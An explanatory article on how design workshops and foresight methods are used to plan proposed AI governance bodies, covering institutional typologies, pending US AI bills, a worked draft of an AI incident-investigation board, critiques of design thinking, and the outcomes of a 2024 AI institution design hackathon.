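# Using Design Thinking and Foresight to Plan AI Governance Institutions That Do Not Yet Exist

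## What is being planned when the institution does not yet exist?

Governments, researchers and campaign groups have proposed dozens of new bodies to oversee artificial intelligence (AI), including licensing agencies, inspectorates, scientific panels and joint laboratories. Most do not yet exist. The people who propose them increasingly use workshops, scenarios, expert surveys and simulations to decide what these bodies should do and how to set them up.

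An institution here is an organisation with a public purpose and some formal standing, together with the rules it applies. Food safety agencies and treaty secretariats are examples. An institution's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that a statute, treaty or charter formally gives it. A body may have the task of investigating accidents but no power to demand documents. An untested institution is a proposed institution that has never operated and so has no record of performance. A roadmap is a plan for creating such an institution that sets out the steps in order, with dates, responsible parties, costs and dependencies (which steps must wait for others).

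Such a plan draws on design thinking and foresight. Design thinking is a way of solving problems by studying the people affected, generating many options, building rough versions and revising them after tests. Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to inform present decisions, not to predict one outcome.

The planning problem can be pictured as a table. Each row is a possible design, such as a board that can compel testimony or one that can only ask for it. Each column is a set of conditions the institution might meet, such as a market with three large AI developers or one with three hundred. Each cell would show how well that design performs under those conditions. Design thinking produces and improves the rows, and foresight produces the columns. Filling in the cells is the hard part, and neither method does it by itself. A team that runs only design workshops tends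 to end up with one polished design and one set of conditions, usually those of the present.

### Where the methods came from

Herbert Simon gave design its broad meaning in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), where he argued that anyone who works out a course of action for turning an existing situation into a preferred one is designing. On his account, an official drafting a welfare policy does the same kind of work as an engineer, so design methods could also be applied to institutions. The workshop routine now called design thinking came later, largely from product design.

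Foresight has a more military origin. In the 1950s, Herman Kahn wrote scenarios at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that grew out of US Air Force work after the Second World War, to make analysts think through how a nuclear war might start and unfold. A scenario is an internally consistent description of one possible future. RAND researchers also developed the Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and may revise their own. The oil company Shell then brought scenarios into business. Before the 1973 embargo, Pierre Wack's planning team had told Shell's managers that oil prices might rise steeply, and the episode made the method famous.

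In 1982 John Robinson, a Canadian energy researcher, proposed backcasting, which starts from a desired future and works backwards to the steps that would lead to it. Most energy forecasts of the time extended existing trends, which showed governments where they were heading but not whether a different future was possible. In the 2000s David Guston and colleagues at Arizona State University, who were studying nanotechnology, combined foresight with public engagement and with social scientists working alongside laboratory researchers. They called this anticipatory governance, and they aimed to build the capacity to manage a technology while it can still be managed.

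Kahn studied war, Wack the oil market and Robinson energy supply. None of these traditions was developed to found public bodies, so a success in any of those fields is only indirect evidence that the same method will produce a workable regulator.

### What kinds of AI body do people propose?

Whoever drafts a new AI body has to settle what it is for, whom it covers and what it has to work with. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, treats these as three axes: purpose, geography and capacity. Stix tries them out on a European AI Agency, a body that the European Parliament had called for and that did not exist. It was a good test case, in Stix's view, because it was likely enough to come about and far enough off for outsiders to influence its structure. (The EU went on to set up an AI Office inside the European Commission instead.)

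Stix distinguishes four roles on the axis of purpose. A coordinator aligns work that others are already doing, as the European Data Protection Board does for national data protection authorities. An analyser gathers information and draws conclusions from it. A developer writes policy proposals that decision-makers are likely to adopt; a European agency in this role might propose new entries for the EU's list of high-risk AI systems. An investigator checks whether companies or governments follow the rules.

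Each role has its own weak point. The more members and topics a coordinator has, the longer it needs to agree on a common position. An analyser that depends on private data has to trust whoever supplies it, and a client who also frames the question can unintentionally bias the answer. A developer needs a mandate that outlasts election cycles, which is hard to secure. Several governments tried to appoint commissioners for future generations, but Stix notes that most of these efforts soon failed.

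The investigator raises the sharpest questions about power. It may have to rely on public information and what the organisation under investigation chooses to share, or it may have a legal right to internal documents, data and audits. It may act only on request, or on its own initiative, and it may impose penalties itself or leave them to another body. It also has to stay independent of the organisations whose information it needs. Stix expects investigators to be worthwhile mainly once binding rules exist, since they have little to enforce while the rules are voluntary.

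An institution's geographic scope depends partly on the technology it governs. Self-driving cars that cross borders need common testing procedures, whereas one country can supervise the AI in its own public services. A multi-country body pools resources and limits fragmentation, but it also amplifies its founders' views, and states may join against their own interest because staying outside looks worse. The institution's capacity includes both equipment and people. A regulator without its own computing power or test facilities has to take the industry's word for what is technically possible. Outside experts do not fully solve this, because staff need considerable expertise just to ask them the right questions.

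*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new international bodies and sorts them by function into seven models. It uses "institution" broadly, to include formal organisations with a founding document, treaty secretariats and loose groupings such as the G7. For each model, the right-hand column below gives a roughly comparable, well-known body from outside AI governance.

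| Model | What such a body does | A body of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establishes shared knowledge without prescribing policy | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Helps states agree on a response and sets informal norms | G20 |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Brings national rules into line | International Civil Aviation Organization |
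| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Checks compliance | International Atomic Energy Agency, through its nuclear inspections |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Prepares for crises and helps contain them | Financial Stability Board |
| International joint research | Pools money and scientists | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Spreads the gains of a technology | Gavi, the vaccine alliance |

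The two schemes overlap only in part. Stix's analyser resembles the first model and the coordinator resembles the third, but emergency response, joint research and the sharing of benefits have no close counterpart among Stix's four roles. Real proposals also cut across the categories. In 2023, Mulgan and others proposed a Global AI Observatory, which Maas and Villalobos place under scientific consensus-building. It would keep a standardised database of AI incidents, register important AI systems, draft model laws and publish an annual report. In Stix's terms, it would be an analyser that also does some of a developer's work.

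Most proposals model the new institution on an existing one, which can mislead planners. The most common model is the IPCC. In 2018 France and Canada envisaged a similar panel for AI, but the result was the Global Partnership on AI. Roberts, one of the critics in the review, points out that the IPCC followed almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments, and that scientists agree much less about some AI risks. Copying the IPCC's charter would not provide that groundwork.

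States can also govern a technology internationally without creating a new body, by relying on the reach of one country's domestic law, applying existing international rules as they stand, or adapting existing organisations. Maas and Villalobos concentrate on new institutions because these may be better placed to deal with what is novel about advanced AI, but they warn that proposals modelled on decades-old organisations often underestimate how much world politics has changed. States now tend to extend existing institutions rather than create new ones.

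### Bodies still on paper in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress, each of which would place a new AI regulator inside the Commerce Department. All three would set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The institutions they would create are otherwise rather different.

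- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing body: a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would carry out the tests.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verifiers, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would test models before internal or external use. It would make models meet government safety standards, and it would let the regulator require companies to keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow.

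The three institutions share a geography on Stix's axes but differ in purpose and capacity. The SAFE regulator would combine Stix's developer and investigator roles, and would need enough skilled staff to work inside several companies at once. The other two would need fewer testers of their own and more people who can judge tests done by others. The power to block a release belongs to another role, the enforcer, which Stix mentions but does not discuss further.

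The texts are still changing. The SAFE AI Act appeared as an outline on 19 November and as a discussion draft in a release that Targeted News Service carried on 2 December. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act a day later. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer called the outline "a roadmap towards a safer AI future" and a blueprint on which the sponsors wanted comments. He was using "roadmap" in its everyday political sense. A roadmap for the regulator itself would at least have to set out who hires the evaluators, in what order, and with what money during the 18 months that Hashim and colleagues say would pass before most of the draft's measures took effect.

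Another proposed American body is larger. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). A department that has to keep a technology from ever existing would do quite different work from a regulator that decides which models may go on sale, even if they hired from the same pool of engineers.

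### What planners of an untested institution lack

Design thinking normally begins with watching people use something. A regulator that does not yet exist has no users to watch, so planners talk to stand-ins: people whom an AI system has harmed, company lawyers who would have to answer the regulator's letters, and inspectors from other industries. Stand-ins can describe their present difficulties, but they can only guess how they would behave under a body with real powers. A company that expects to be regulated also has reason to give answers that serve its own interests.

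Planners also lack performance data. An agency that has operated for ten years has records of its caseloads, delays, costs, complaints and lost court cases, so a reformer can look up which kind of case takes longest. For an untested institution, planners have to assume these figures or take them from another body, and figures from another body are useful only to the extent that the two are alike.

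Unsettled legal authority affects almost every other choice. Planners who started work on the Commerce regulator today would not know whether it will license models, run its own tests or set binding standards. They could prepare for all three at extra cost, or bet on one.

Often there is also no agreed client with the authority to accept a design and the means to carry it out. For example, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026, with Trahan, a Democrat, among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill aimed to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state regulations. By December, the revised version left stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte was not formally on it, though he was still in talks with Trahan. A design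 team that had taken its brief from the July sponsors would have lost one of those sponsors and part of its brief within five months.

Reforming an existing agency is different because planners can interview its staff, read the statute that defines its powers and take proposals to a director who can approve or reject them. The SAFE AI Act is partly a reform of this kind, since it would give major powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's existing AI testing centre. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about its independence. Anyone who plans to give CAISI power over AI companies can start from those facts, while the planners of Sanders's department have nothing comparable.

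The contrast is one of degree, though, because an existing agency with a new mandate is also untested in the new part of its work. CAISI has tested models, but it has never ordered a company to slow its research, and its record is little guide to how it would handle a lawsuit over such an order.

Reform is not always the safer choice either. Stix suggests that building from scratch may be quicker, cheaper and more effective than spending years and political goodwill on changing a body with another purpose. A new institution still needs careful planning, mainly because, as the same paper notes, institutions are difficult to change once they exist, and early choices about members and procedures limit what they can do later. This makes it more valuable to find mistakes during planning, but no easier, and theorists of institutional design have further reasons to expect a body to depart from its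 plan.

Suppose a national government intends to found a public board that investigates serious AI incidents, much as accident boards investigate plane crashes. The board would establish what happened, publish its findings and recommend changes. Its purpose on Stix's first axis (investigator) and its geography (one country) are clear. Nearly everything else is undecided, including what counts as serious, whether the board may demand a developer's internal records, whether it may punish anyone, and how many investigators it needs. The number of investigators depends on how many incidents would reach the board each year and how long each would take to investigate, and nobody knows either number.

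## How does a design workshop turn a governance problem into a draft institution?

The incident board so far has a purpose, a country and a list of undecided questions. In a design workshop, participants write down provisional answers to those questions so that people who know about accidents, AI systems or public money can find the mistakes. Many workshops follow some version of the double diamond, a process that Britain's Design Council launched in 2004. Its diagram shows two diamonds side by side, one for the problem and one for the solution. Each diamond widens as participants gather possibilities and narrows as they choose among them.

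The Design Council's *Framework for Innovation* divides the process into four phases. Participants *discover* by spending time with people whom the issue affects, then *define* the problem again using what they learned. They *develop* a range of answers, often with outsiders, and *deliver* by testing several on a small scale, dropping those that fail and improving the others. The term "deliver" is slightly misleading, because a team can complete all four phases without launching anything.

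### From a complaint to a draft

For the incident board, the team might start by framing the problem. It would turn a complaint, such as a minister's remark that nobody learns from AI accidents, into the open question "How might the country find out why AI systems cause serious harm?" Asking how many investigators the board needs would come too early, since it assumes that a board is the answer.

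Next the team lists the groups that the problem or a new institution would affect. These would include injured people, developers, companies that use AI systems, insurers, the police, existing accident investigators and the finance ministry. Using interviews, court cases and press reports, the team records what each group knows, what it wants and how it could help or obstruct. Interviews might show that companies investigate their own accidents but that their lawyers advise them to keep the findings private. The problem would then be that nobody outside the company sees the results. This differs slightly from the minister's complaint, so the team would rewrite its question.

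When generating options, participants propose as many different answers to the rewritten question as possible and hold back their criticism. One answer is a board, but Parliament could instead require companies to publish their own findings, an existing regulator could add an accident unit, or a neutral body could collect confidential reports, as happens in aviation.

Participants need criteria to choose among the options, and they often plot each one on a grid of impact against effort. Each option must also be lawful. If the constitution reserves a power for the courts, even a cheap and effective board cannot hold it. The step should end with two or three designs and written reasons for rejecting the rest, because a parliamentary committee may later ask why ministers turned down a cheaper option.

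The team then builds a prototype of each remaining idea, shows it to testers and revises it. This produces a list of objections, a record of which ones the team accepted, and a second draft. When an objection concerns the problem itself, the team goes back to the beginning, which the Design Council treats as a normal part of the process.

### What changes when the product is an institution

The Design Council developed the double diamond from case studies of the design departments at 11 global firms, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Double Diamond*. Designers in a firm can usually take a pleased customer as a good sign, but the "users" of an incident board include the developers it will investigate, who did not choose to deal with it. A board that pleased all of them would probably be too weak to find anything out.

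The team still needs testers from those companies because they know where the records are and how long they are kept. If a developer's lawyer objects that the company does not keep the record the board wants, the team has to change the draft, but the clause may be right as written if the objection is that the demand would embarrass the company.

Government also limits trial and error. *Public Design Evidence Review* (Kimbell, Mealings and colleagues, 2025), a literature review for the British civil service, describes a tension between designers, who learn what to do by trying things, and governments, which want a justification before they act. Experiments on social problems can be politically and morally risky, and officials have to account for the failures.

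A team can partly get around this problem by experimenting on paper. An institutional prototype is a cheap, partial version of an institution that a team builds for others to criticise, and different forms reveal different faults. A draft charter clause lets lawyers check what the body could and could not demand. In a mock ruling, the team applies the charter to a made-up case and writes the decision, which often reveals wording that two readers understand differently. A staffing plan leads the team to ask whether enough qualified people exist, and a budget makes them decide what the body would stop doing if money ran short. *Prototyping framework*, a guide for policymakers, places this work before any pilot because it helps a team specify what the pilot should look like. Pilots involve real cases and real staff, so mistakes in them have more serious consequences.

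### The board on one page

Here is a first prototype of the board, with questions that testers might put to it. All the figures are invented.

| Part of the draft | First version | A tester's question |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out why serious AI incidents happened and publish the findings within 12 months. No power to punish. | Can an injured person's lawyer use the findings in court? If so, will anyone talk to the board? |
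| Serious incident | A death, a serious injury or a loss above $10 million in which an AI system played a part. | Does a near miss count? |
| Who opens a case | The board's chair. Ministers may ask but not order. | What if the system belongs to a ministry? |
| Access to records | The developer must hand over internal records within 30 days of a request. | What if another company ran the system and holds the logs? |
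| Staff | 15 investigators, 5 lawyers and administrators. | Can the board match what AI companies pay? |
| Budget | $4 million a year. | Which cases does the board drop if twice as many arrive? |
| Review | Parliament reviews the board after five years. | Who can change the definition of "serious" before then? |

The drafters calculated the staff and budget lines by assuming 12 investigations a year, each occupying two investigators for six months. That makes 12 × 2 × 0.5 = 12 investigator-years of work. If investigators spend 80% of their time on cases and the rest on leave, training and recruitment, the board needs 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 of them. Five other staff bring the total to 20, and at an average cost of $150,000 each, salaries come to $3 million. The drafters added $1 million for outside testing.

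A mock ruling would test the page harder. Suppose an AI agent handling a bank's payments sent $15 million to the wrong accounts overnight. The team drafts a letter demanding the developer's records. A tester who has worked as a company lawyer, playing the developer, replies that the bank ran the agent and deletes its logs after 30 days. The access clause covers only the developer, so the logs are gone before the team can obtain them. In the second draft, the clause covers any organisation that built, supplied or operated the system, and each must preserve its records from the day it learns of the incident.

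The fault would have affected the staffing plan too. If disputes over records lengthen each investigation from six months to nine, a case takes 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 investigator-years instead of one, and the same 15 people complete 8 investigations a year instead of 12. Testers can find such a fault in an afternoon, but they cannot tell the team whether the country will have 12 serious incidents a year or 120.

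Testers also need a way to notice what the page leaves out. In *Designing New Institutions*, Geoff Mulgan (2024) lists twelve dimensions for designers to consider before legal documents, funding options and recruitment. The three fundamentals are task, people and ethos. The three external dimensions are the resources the organisation depends on, its boundaries, and its dealings with other bodies. The three internal dimensions are its ties to a place or to assets, its structure, and how it handles knowledge. The last three dimensions, which concern change, are growth, evolution and emergencies.

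The one-page board design covers task and boundaries reasonably well, but it has no rules for emergencies, such as whether the board may issue a same-day public warning if a faulty system is still injuring people during an investigation, and who would sign it. The design is also weak on evolution. Mulgan warns that overly rigid founding documents can quickly become redundant, and changing a $10 million threshold written into a statute would require a new act of parliament each time.

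### The Institutional Architecture Lab

Mulgan, a professor at University College London, argues in *Designing new public institutions for the UK in the 2020s and beyond* that hardly anyone is trained to design institutions, and that there is no centre of expertise in the subject in Britain or elsewhere. Hundreds of centres study how businesses organise themselves. Political parties and governments tend to set up a committee or commission a consultancy, and often end up reusing a familiar model. Many British bodies did not last, including the regional development agencies and the UK Film Council. Mulgan suggests that governments may have set up too many of them to appear active, or copied standard forms that did not suit the task. Designers may also have thought about authority, finance and organisation charts but not about culture or relationships.

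In his December 2025 slides, *Design, Policy and Government*, Mulgan adds that most public institutions look much like their equivalents of 20 or 50 years ago. In *The trouble with our institutions* (Philea, 2026), he and Juha Leppänen extend the complaint to AI, arguing that companies built powerful systems while people did very little work on designing institutions to govern them.

Mulgan and Leppänen have an interest here, since they co-founded the Institutional Architecture Lab (TIAL) to fill the gap. They give examples but don't compare carefully designed bodies with carelessly designed ones. Mulgan also accepts that governments abolished some bodies for political symbolism, which good design might not have prevented. But the Institute for Government, a think tank with no stake in the lab, found a similar gap. The institute's *How to set up a public body* draws ten lessons from interviews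 with people who helped create six British bodies over two decades. Matthew Gill, who wrote it, said in the institute's announcement that nobody had clearly set out these lessons before, and that many questions about the funding, governance and remit of 17 newly announced bodies remained unanswered.

TIAL's *A Guide to Designing New Institutions* divides the work into preparation, design, socialisation and implementation. Design covers structures, capabilities, processes and resources, which is roughly what a workshop can draft. Socialisation means securing support and legitimacy. According to TIAL's *Legitimacy*, legitimacy lies in the beliefs of the people who deal with an institution or live under it, so drafters cannot secure it through a charter's text alone. For the incident board, socialisation might take months of talks with victims' groups, developers and opposition parties, and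 the double diamond has no separate phase for that.

TIAL also wrote the later playbook, *Designing New Institutions and Renewing Existing Ones*, from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). It offers six guiding principles, including simplicity and a role for citizens as co-creators.

### Ninety minutes on the EU AI Act

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) documents a small case of widening and narrowing from start to finish. In November 2025, three AI engineers, four software developers and a product manager from an AI start-up met to work out how their team could comply with the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. The company's products were not high-risk under the Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case later ones were. They allowed 90 minutes, the most they thought the company could spare.

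Much of the work of narrowing the problem came before the workshop, when the researchers extracted 14 requirements from the Act, grouped them under six themes and checked them with the chief technology officer. In the workshop, three small groups took two themes each, wrote down what the team already did and proposed ways of meeting each requirement. Everyone then discussed the proposals and placed them on a grid of impact against effort. Afterwards, the researchers refined the results, agreed a 12-month roadmap with the chief technology officer and entered the tasks in the company's ordinary project-management system.

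The developers already wanted some of what the Act requires. It calls for automatic logs, and the team had been planning a logging tool to trace errors that customers reported. A check found that the product already met the requirement that users know they are dealing with AI. But participants placed technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management in the low-impact, high-effort corner of the grid, labelled "Money Pit". Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos noticed that participants rated a requirement highly when it helped users or developers, and poorly when it mainly helped auditors and regulators.

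Anyone designing an investigator faces this risk. If the incident board's planners asked a room of developers to rank possible powers by impact, the developers might well put a duty to keep records for investigators in the Money Pit, even though the board could do little without it.

The case is also modest. Jarvers was the company's own AI governance officer, and the study followed implementation for only eight weeks. After the session, seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance requirements compete with product quality for time and resources. One participant complained that the requirements "could mean everything and nothing", even after the researchers had simplified them.

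Adapting an existing firm is far easier than founding a board, for much the same reasons that reforming an agency is easier. The firm's participants knew their own daily work, and the chief technology officer could turn the results into tasks. EU legislators had also already written the requirements, while the board's planners would have to propose their own.

### Does design thinking stop too early?

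Critics of design thinking often complain that designers leave before anyone has to carry out their ideas. *Design thinking was supposed to fix the world* (MIT Technology Review, 2023) gives the example of San Francisco's school cafeterias, where the design consultancy IDEO spent five months in 2013 and delivered ten recommendations. The vending machines it proposed needed a stable internet connection, which many of the sites lacked. A planned app never appeared because the school district would have needed a new department to keep it up to date. A few years later, about the same number of pupils or fewer were choosing the school lunch, although enrolment had grown.

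IDEO's non-profit offshoot had a similar experience in Zambia. It opened three model nail salons where teenagers could get advice on contraception, and the project won a design award in 2016. The plan was to have ten salons by 2017, but neither IDEO nor its partner ever reported reaching that number. The offshoot's leaders later wrote that the country's network of health funding and services had made expansion too expensive and complicated.

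In both cases, the problem was staffing, infrastructure or money, not what the user would see. Drafting a staffing plan for the app or a budget for the tenth salon would have taken little effort and might have exposed the problem in time. So the complaint is partly about what the designers chose to prototype.

Defenders can point to San Francisco, where the district has since renovated more than 70 of its 114 cafeterias. Angela McKee Brown, whom the district hired to continue the work, told MIT Technology Review that IDEO's process had made people believe in the project. Tim Brown, IDEO's former chief executive, said that the firm now spends much more time on the ground and helps clients build their own design skills. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can Design Thinking Succeed in Your Organization?* blames disappointing results partly on participants who neither understand the process nor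 have the skills for it, and recommends preparing the organisation first. That advice is little help with an untested institution, because there is no organisation to prepare.

Dividing the work among different roles may be a better answer. In *How to build an institution*, van Basshuysen (2020) studies the redesign of the National Resident Matching Program, which assigns new American doctors to hospital training posts, and finds that economists played three complementary roles. As designers, they formalised the policy goals and modelled possible mechanisms. As engineers, they refined the design with experiments and computer analysis. As plumbers, they put it into practice and fixed it when necessary. A workshop covers part of the designer's role. The board would still need people to implement and repair the design, and its planners should decide who will do this work, and who will pay them,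 before the consultants leave.

### Does it protect the status quo?

Natasha Iskander of New York University made a more political charge in *Design Thinking Is Fundamentally Conservative and Preserves the Status Quo* (2018). A reply from a design consultancy, Foossa's *Is design thinking fundamentally conservative?* (2018), summarizes Iskander's argument that the method is poorly defined, gives an old approach a new name, helps to sell expensive consultants, and leaves designers and other elites in control of the creative process. Foossa also quotes Iskander's objection that design thinking treats problem solving as "the remit of the powerful".

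Foossa replies that practitioners decide whether to use the method democratically. A playful workshop can get powerful people to talk to the people they affect, and harder conversations about power can follow once participants trust the facilitators. But Foossa admits that organisations may enjoy the workshop and then go back to what they know. *Design Thinking is not a Silver Bullet*, another practitioner's response, rejects the charge about the status quo but accepts that the method lacks a clear definition and that the evidence for many of its supposed benefits is anecdotal.

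Iskander's objection is about who controls the method, so calling it a neutral tool does not really answer it. Whoever pays for a workshop usually has a large say in the opening question. If AI developers paid, the question might become how companies can share lessons from accidents, and participants might never discuss a power to compel testimony. But the objection should be weighed against the alternatives. The committees and consultancies that Mulgan describes also recycle old models, and a team that follows the double diamond properly will at least have spoken to some injured people before it drafts anything.

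The evidence does not show clearly how much this helps. Kimbell and colleagues call the findings on design in government positive but varied, and found it hard to trace particular outcomes to particular practices. They also found few studies of design in policy development, as opposed to public services. Healthcare has one of the larger bodies of research, on projects in which patients and staff redesign a service together. A 2022 overview found little quantitative evidence that these projects substantially improved patients' or staff's experience, even though the hospitals already had patients, staff and complaints to study. For a body that does not exist yet, the better argument for a workshop is that it takes little time. Participants can discover in an afternoon that the access clause misses the bank's logs, before the clause becomes law and correcting it takes another act of parliament.

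## What have workshops on new AI institutions produced?

Workshops on new AI institutions have so far produced many drafts but very few organisations. One of the best-documented workshops was a hackathon, an event at which teams build something in a day or two. Two non-profits, the Foresight Institute and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), held it in San Francisco on 5 and 6 February 2024. Foresight supports early-stage science and technology, and FLI works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm.

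The hackathon focused on transformative AI, meaning future AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Erkers (2024), in *Existential Hope Transformative AI Institution Design Hackathon*, counts 61 people at the event, including mentors and judges. They included AI researchers, policy analysts, software engineers and funders. The call for participants, *AI Institution Design Hackathon EAG Bay Area Satellite Event*, promised a reading list and a survey beforehand on AI's likely benefits, the problems ahead and how well existing institutions were governing it.

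### From 36 goals to nine prototypes

In the first phase, *scan*, participants drew up 36 goals for transformative AI and sorted the leading ones into six categories. Each person had three votes. Global governance and cooperation received 40 votes, safe and ethical development 31, human potential 26, sustainable development and equality 17, and shared knowledge and scenario planning 14 each. Small groups then listed the institutions already working towards each goal.

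In the second phase, *focus*, participants chose the nine goals they thought most tractable and formed teams around them. Each team wrote down what held existing institutions back and sketched something better. The AI evaluations team, for example, noted that the US standards agency NIST lacked money, equipment and expertise, and that the EU's AI Office had trouble attracting skilled staff. Mentors advised the teams, and then there was a round of red-teaming, in which critics attack a draft to find its weak points.

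In the third phase, *act*, the teams built prototypes, planned how to turn them into working institutions and presented the results to six judges. A prototype could be an app, a policy draft or a simulation, among other things. The judges gave each proposal three scores from 1 to 100, for its expected benefit to society, its feasibility and the quality of its prototype. The winning team received $10,000, and the two teams that tied for second place received $5,000 each.

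The first two phases resemble the double diamond, but no phase included interviews with people whom AI had harmed or with staff of the institutions the teams were criticising. The teams' diagnoses rested on what participants already knew. The votes also had little bearing on the prizes, since one of the runners-up came from scenario planning, which had tied for last place in the voting.

### Three winners and two other proposals

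The winning proposal, the Flourishing Foundation, would encourage companies to build consumer AI products that improve people's well-being. It would publish a well-being index, use it to certify products and organisations, and update the ratings as users reported their experience. It would also run a fellowship and support new companies. The certificate is the part most like an institution in the sense used here, because buyers and perhaps regulators could rely on it. It is also the hardest part to establish, since a company that expects a poor rating has no reason to apply.

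The Global Deliberation Coordinator, which shared second place, would convene assemblies whose makeup reflects the world's population. Members would study and discuss a question, such as how to govern AI, and then make recommendations. Governments, companies and international organisations could commission an assembly. The team's first step was to seek an advance market commitment, a promise by future customers to pay for something that does not yet exist. Gavi has used such commitments to get manufacturers to supply vaccines. By seeking one, an untested institution can find out early whether it has any clients.

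The other runner-up, the Scenario Planning Institution, would publish models and stories about AI futures that companies, large countries and armed forces tend to overlook. The plan for it began with an executive director, modelling experts and an advisory board.

The Evals for Evals Institute did not win a prize, but its plan was among the most concrete. Developers often have their models evaluated before release, but they could choose a lenient evaluator and advertise the result, a practice known as safety washing. The institute would certify the evaluators. Its team planned to draft the requirements, consult industry and academics, publish a white paper and then press the European Commission, which had not asked for the scheme, to adopt it.

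The fifth proposal was a World Convention on Transformative Artificial Intelligence. Its team included José Jaime Villalobos, who had co-written the review of 49 proposals for international AI institutions the year before. Governments and others would promise to take part in a global conference once AI passed certain technical milestones. States that disagree about how soon transformative AI will arrive could all sign, because the promise would require little of them if the technology never came. But the team still had to define the milestones, and somebody would have to decide when AI had passed one. A government that had lost interest could argue that AI had not yet passed the milestone.

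### Plans without dates

The organisers asked every team for a path from prototype to working institution, with milestones, stakeholders, first actions, and a rough timeline and budget. In the published report, none of the nine lists of next steps contains a date or a sum of money. The teams may have given the judges both, but an outside funder reading the report cannot tell how much money a proposal needs or whether its team is behind schedule.

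Some lists do at least put the work in a sensible order. The Delphi Collaboration Protocol, a proposed platform on which many contributors would build shared models of the world, would start with problems whose answers were already known. Its team could then see whether the platform worked before anyone used it on a real crisis. (Despite the name, the proposal is not a Delphi survey.)

The "success metrics" vary even more. The Flourishing Foundation would count publishing an index and launching a certificate as success, and anyone could check whether it had done so. The Global Deliberation Coordinator aimed to make trusted decisions that people carry out, but one of its metrics, delivering "respected and impactful decisions", restates that aim and gives no way to measure it. The SECHI Institute, a one-person proposal for software to help manage the Earth, listed "successfully dealing with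 all of the major global crises that presently confront us". By that measure, it would look like a failure for decades even if its software worked well.

A usable measure specifies an event that might not happen by a set date. For the deliberation proposal, the measure might be whether, within 18 months, an organisation pays for an assembly and publishes its response to each recommendation. The incident board's aim of learning from accidents could be measured by whether it publishes findings within 12 months in at least 10 of its first 12 cases. A board could meet that target with shallow investigations, so it would also need a measure of quality, such as how many recommendations developers adopt.

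The grants were small compared with the work the teams had planned. The incident board's drafters assumed that each employee would cost $150,000 a year, and at that rate the top prize would pay one person for about three and a half weeks. It might cover a survey or a legal opinion, but a team that wanted to employ an executive director would need another source of money almost immediately.

### What had become of the nine by late 2026

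Three months after the event, the Foresight Institute's two leaders reported on FLI's website that all three winners were "being incubated into real-world institutions" (Duettmann and Erkers, 2024, *Designing Governance for Transformative AI*). The later evidence is more mixed.

| Proposal | What it would provide | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing Foundation | Well-being ratings for AI products | Active under a slightly different name |
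| Global Deliberation Coordinator | Global citizens' assemblies on request | No organisation of that name found; a team member leads related work |
| Scenario Planning Institution | Studies of overlooked AI futures | Renamed by May 2024; no later trace found |
| Evals for Evals Institute | Certificates for AI evaluators | Not traced here |
| World Convention on Transformative AI | A global conference, triggered by technical milestones | Not traced here |
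| Common Knowledge Generator | A platform of verified information | Not traced here |
| Delphi Collaboration Protocol | Shared models of the world for decision-makers | Not traced here |
| Open Source BCI Project | Open software for brain-computer interfaces | Not traced here |
| SECHI Institute | Simulation software for managing the Earth | Not traced here |

The winning proposal is the clearest case of a proposal with an organisation behind it, but the organisation existed before the proposal. The Foresight Institute (2024) described the Flourishing Foundation in a newsletter after the event as "currently known as Conscious Tech Collective", a group which Mingzhu He, a member of the winning team, had founded. By 2026 Mingzhu He was running the Flourishing Systems Foundation in San Francisco. According to its *Incubating Human Tech*, the foundation had held a six-week pilot incubator with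 27 teams, one of the steps in the 2024 plan.

Work on the index has moved more slowly. *Metrics with a Soul*, an event notice, shows that the foundation was still designing its indicators of flourishing. Another notice, *Vision Games 2126*, lists research into new metrics alongside education and local experiments. Neither mentions a certificate for AI products, and Duettmann and Erkers had already left the certificate out when they described the foundation as an innovation lab in May 2024. The parts that survived most visibly are those a small group can run by itself, whereas a certificate needs companies to submit to it and buyers to trust it.

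Work on the deliberation proposal has continued mainly through members of its team. One of them, Aviv Ovadya, leads the AI & Democracy Foundation, a non-profit that promotes citizens' assemblies and similar methods. According to the foundation's *About* page, its staff have designed or led more than 30 deliberative processes for governments and public utilities. The foundation does not describe itself as a product of the hackathon, and Ovadya's essay *Reimagining Democracy for AI* had already proposed the idea, as "democracy-as-a-service", before the event.

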